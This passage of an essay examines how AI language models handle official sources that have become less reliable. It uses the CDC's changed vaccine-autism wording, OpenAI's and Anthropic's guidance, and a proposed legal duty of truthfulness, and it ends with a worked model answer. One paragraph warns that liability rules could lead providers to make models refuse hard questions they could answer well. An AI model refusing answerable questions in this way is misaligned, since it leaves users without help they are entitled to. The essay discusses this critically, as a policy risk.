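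OpenAI's 2025 rules describe refusing to discuss a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda", because it supports the status quo. One example is a question about Tiananmen Square. OpenAI's recommended answer describes the protests and massacre of 1989, then adds that China still censors the subject heavily, including in newspapers and textbooks, so many younger people there don't know what happened. The addition is useful because it warns the reader that silence in Chinese sources isn't evidence that nothing happened.

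When a question has no answer, as with the official US unemployment rate for October 2025, saying so is a complete and true answer, not a refusal to give one.

### Matching the policy to the fact

The best policy depends partly on whether a fact is constituted, measured or found. For a constituted fact, a model should normally follow the body that decides it and check whether the decision is still in force. For a measured fact, it makes sense to start from the latest official figure and depart from it only when there is good evidence from sources the agency doesn't control. For a found fact, the model should weigh the official statement as one piece of evidence among others.

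Models using this approach will sometimes misclassify a question. "How many people died in the prison?" sounds like a request for an official statistic, but the official figure may differ from the number of people who died if the prison service decides which deaths to count. A model could give the official count, explain what it leaves out and say whether anyone has checked it independently.

### One model's mistake can reach millions

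A widely used model that misreads the evidence can mislead everyone who asks it the same question. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's errors can repeat across conversations and be harder to correct than one person's. They also want Claude to be careful about pushing its own views, since even a slight push could have a large effect on society.

Suppose 1,000 doctors each have an independent 5 percent chance of misjudging the same question. About 50 of them will get it wrong. A patient who asks three doctors and follows the majority will be misled less than 1 percent of the time. If everyone instead consults one model with the same 5 percent chance of error, there is a 5 percent chance that nearly everyone gets the wrong answer. Asking the model again won't help much, because it will probably make the same mistake.

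Deferring to official bodies can also lead many models to make the same mistake at once. If every popular model had followed the CDC, they would all have changed their answers about vaccines soon after the agency changed its page. Models that each weighed the evidence would have some chance of making different mistakes, though a smaller chance than doctors would, because the models learn from much of the same text.

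A better safeguard is for models to give their reasons and sources, so that users can find and report mistakes. This would help more if developers acted on the reports, since a correction to the model could also reach everyone who asks later.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

Developers can change their own rules whenever they like, and nobody else can enforce them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose a legal duty instead. They worry less about obvious inventions than about "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers with small inaccuracies, oversimplifications or bias. Each mistake may do little harm, but they expect the damage to science, education and shared knowledge to build up over time.

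They first criticize how developers use the term "ground truth". They argue that developers have reduced truth to agreement with training data, so a model tends to repeat whatever appears most often without anyone having checked it. They call language models "incidental truth tellers", which are often right because reliable information is common in the data. Krestnikov's experiments lend this some support, since his small models lost their preference for the truth when the errors in their training text were consistent.

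That description fits current systems less well than it did in 2024. Many now search the web and cite what they find, and developers can train models on questions whose answers a program can check. But these methods don't help much when the pages a model finds are wrong, or when no program can check the claim.

Wachter and colleagues searched EU law for an existing duty and found only limited ones, mostly for particular sectors, professions or state institutions. They examined several newer laws and proposals, including a directive on AI liability that the European Commission has since withdrawn. The most promising precedent they found was a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. They consider these suggestions strikingly similar to a chatbot's answers.

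They think voluntary measures can help but aren't enough, because truthfulness competes with aims such as helpfulness, profit and winning customers. The duty they propose would apply to companies that provide general-purpose models and to commercial products built on them. It would require providers to reduce careless speech, align their models with truth through open, democratic processes, and use more varied and representative sources.

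One objection is that democratic processes don't reliably produce true statements. An elected president chose the health secretary who had the CDC's page rewritten, and the Senate confirmed him. Wachter and colleagues could fairly reply that officials made that change without the usual specialist review, so the process was hardly open. But that reply suggests that openness and expert review protect the truth more than democratic control does.

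A wider range of sources could also make answers worse. If a provider had to represent every major body of opinion on vaccines, its model might mislead a parent with false balance. Variety helps most when the sources have checked the facts independently.

Liability could also make models less useful. If the law punished false answers but not refusals, providers would have a reason to make their models decline difficult questions, including many they could answer well. A court would also have to decide what was true, and would face the same problems as the people who write answer keys. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that removing all errors before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge to check answers against.

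A duty to follow set procedures would avoid some of these problems. The law could require providers to publish how they rank sources, watch for retractions and unexplained reversals, record the pages used for each answer, and correct known errors within a fixed time. A regulator could check compliance without ruling on whether vaccines cause autism. The duty would also fit Wachter and colleagues' demand for openness. A provider could still follow every step and trust a bad source, so the duty would reduce careless mistakes but not guarantee true answers.

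### A worked answer

Most answers don't need a comment on the condition of their sources. OpenAI's 2025 rule of thumb was to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and a model could apply the same rule to a source that has got worse. A parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child needs to know why the CDC's page shouldn't settle the matter, but someone checking the date of a public holiday doesn't need to hear about problems at a government department.

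An answer for that parent should include the claim, its source, the source's condition and how much confidence is left:

> There is no good evidence that vaccines cause autism. Large studies in several countries have found no link, and the evidence is strongest for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Since November 2025, the CDC's website has said that studies have not ruled out a link. The US health secretary ordered that change without the usual scientific review, and no significant new research prompted it, so it is weak evidence of a link. Researchers have studied some other infant vaccines less directly, so there is a little more uncertainty about them, but nothing reliable suggests that they cause autism either.

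The answer begins with the claim because the parent asked about it. It then cites the studies, so its conclusion doesn't depend on the CDC's old statement or its new one. It mentions the CDC because the parent may well come across the page, and it explains the agency's condition through events that a reader can check. Calling the agency "no longer trustworthy" would also cast doubt on its advice that has nothing to do with vaccines.

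The remaining confidence differs between vaccines, so one general warning at the end would be less accurate than a confidence level for each vaccine. The odds calculation for the CDC's page supports keeping that confidence high.

If a journalist asks what the CDC currently says, the model should begin with the agency's wording and the date it checked the page, then add briefly that the wording conflicts with the research. If the CDC later restored its old review procedure and published a new assessment, the model should read that assessment and give it more weight, even if it contradicted the answer above.
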